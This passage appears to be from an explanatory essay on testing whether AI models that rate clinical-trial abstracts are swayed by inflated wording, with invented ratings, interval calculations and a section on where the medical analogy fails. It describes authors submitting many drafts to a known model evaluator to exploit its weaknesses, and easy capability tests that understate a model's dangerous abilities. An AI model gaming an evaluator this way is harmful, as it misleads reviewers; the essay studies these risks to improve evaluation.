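Researchers would write four abstracts for each invented trial, combining a weak or strong result with a restrained or inflated conclusion. The weak result might be a hazard ratio of 0.97 with an interval from 0.80 to 1.18, and the strong one 0.60 with an interval from 0.49 to 0.73. The restrained conclusion would only name the outcome and refer to the estimate, while the inflated one would call the treatment an effective new option. Each conclusion would be worded identically for both results, and the rest of the abstract would stay the same. The rating scale would need to extend high enough for the inflated conclusion to raise the rating of even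 a strong result.

The table shows mean ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, from five imaginary evaluators. The wording effect is the average rise in rating when the conclusion is inflated instead of restrained. The result effect is the average rise in rating when the result is strong instead of weak.

| Evaluator | Weak, restrained | Weak, inflated | Strong, restrained | Strong, inflated | Wording effect | Result effect |
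|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses only the conclusion | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Distrusts everything | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses only the figures | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Uses both | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

Three of the five evaluators have a wording effect of zero, but only the one that uses the figures also has a large result effect. The evaluator that uses both the wording and the figures is imperfect but useful, since wording changes its ratings about a fifth as much as a strong result does.

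Researchers could also show the model a weak result with an inflated conclusion and a strong result with a restrained one, then ask which treatment is better. A model that used the figures would always choose correctly, and one that used only the conclusions would always choose wrongly. Guessing would be right half the time, so only accuracy above 50% would earn credit.

To see how precise such a test would be, suppose researchers ran it on 40 invented trials. For each trial, they subtract the rating with the restrained conclusion from the rating with the inflated one, then average this difference over the two results. Suppose the 40 averaged differences have a mean of 0.8 points and a standard deviation of 1.6, both made-up numbers. The standard error is 1.6/√40 = 0.253. With 40 differences, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.02, so the interval is 0.8 ± 0.51, or about 0.29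 to 1.31.

The evaluator in this example is almost certainly responding to wording, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If its developer had decided beforehand to tolerate a wording effect of up to 0.5 points, the evaluator should pass only if the whole interval lies below that margin, as in a non-inferiority trial. Here it does not. A nonsignificant wording effect would not be enough to pass either, just as a nonsignificant difference between two drugs does not show that they are equal. Narrowing the interval to 0.25 points on either side would take about 160 trials.

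If the researchers run the model five times on each abstract, they should average the repeated ratings before calculating the interval, because they still have only 40 trials, not 200. Repetition averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the differences between trials. Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because a clinician who has read one version of an abstract cannot judge another afresh, whereas a model can rate all four in separate sessions without retaining anything.

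### Where the analogy with medicine breaks down

Registration and structured forms rely on a study having one outcome to judge it by, and many AI reports have none. Reuel and colleagues show that even a single score can need several levels of explanation. In their example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" refers to accuracy on one part of one version of that benchmark, as reported by one outside group. A developer can choose among many such scores. If two models are equally good, the new model's largest lead across ten independent benchmarks will average about 1.5 standard errors by chance. An evaluator that finds no planned primary outcome should record its absence and treat the headline score as one the authors selected.

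A drug company wants to show that its drug works, but an AI developer reporting on weapons risks may prefer to show that its model lacks a capability. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no change in capability. On a harder version that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The recommendation came after OpenAI's report, so this is not evidence of spin, but it shows how an easy test can make a more capable model look no more dangerous. An evaluator that had learned to look only for exaggerated benefits would miss that kind of error.

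Authors can also write for a known evaluator. They cannot test an abstract on the human reviewers who will judge it, but if a conference announces which model it uses, they can submit hundreds of drafts to that model and keep the highest-scoring one. Some of the changes would improve the paper, and others would exploit the model's weaknesses. Experiments by Thomas and colleagues suggest that tricks tuned to one model often fail on another, though the experiments manipulated prompts, not papers. Choosing the evaluator after the deadline might therefore help, but the protection could fall to about 50% within a single developer's models. The form described earlier would also still be open to selective reporting of the numbers themselves.

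Finally, copies of one model share errors, so averaging their ratings helps less than averaging ratings whose errors are more independent. If each rating has an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two ratings have a correlation of ρ, the average of n ratings has an error with standard deviation σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). As an invented example, ρ might be 0.2 for people with different training and 0.8 for copies of one model. Averaging five ratings would then reduce the error by 40% for the people but only 8% for the copies, and no number of copies could reduce it by more than 11%. Different models do make partly different mistakes. In the outcome-matching test, the vote of three models had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.75 for the best single model.

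Averaging evaluators' judgments cannot remove an error they all share, such as accepting "at least as effective" after a nonsignificant result. Among many human reviewers, some would probably object to that phrase, but a journal that relied on a single model could let it through every time.
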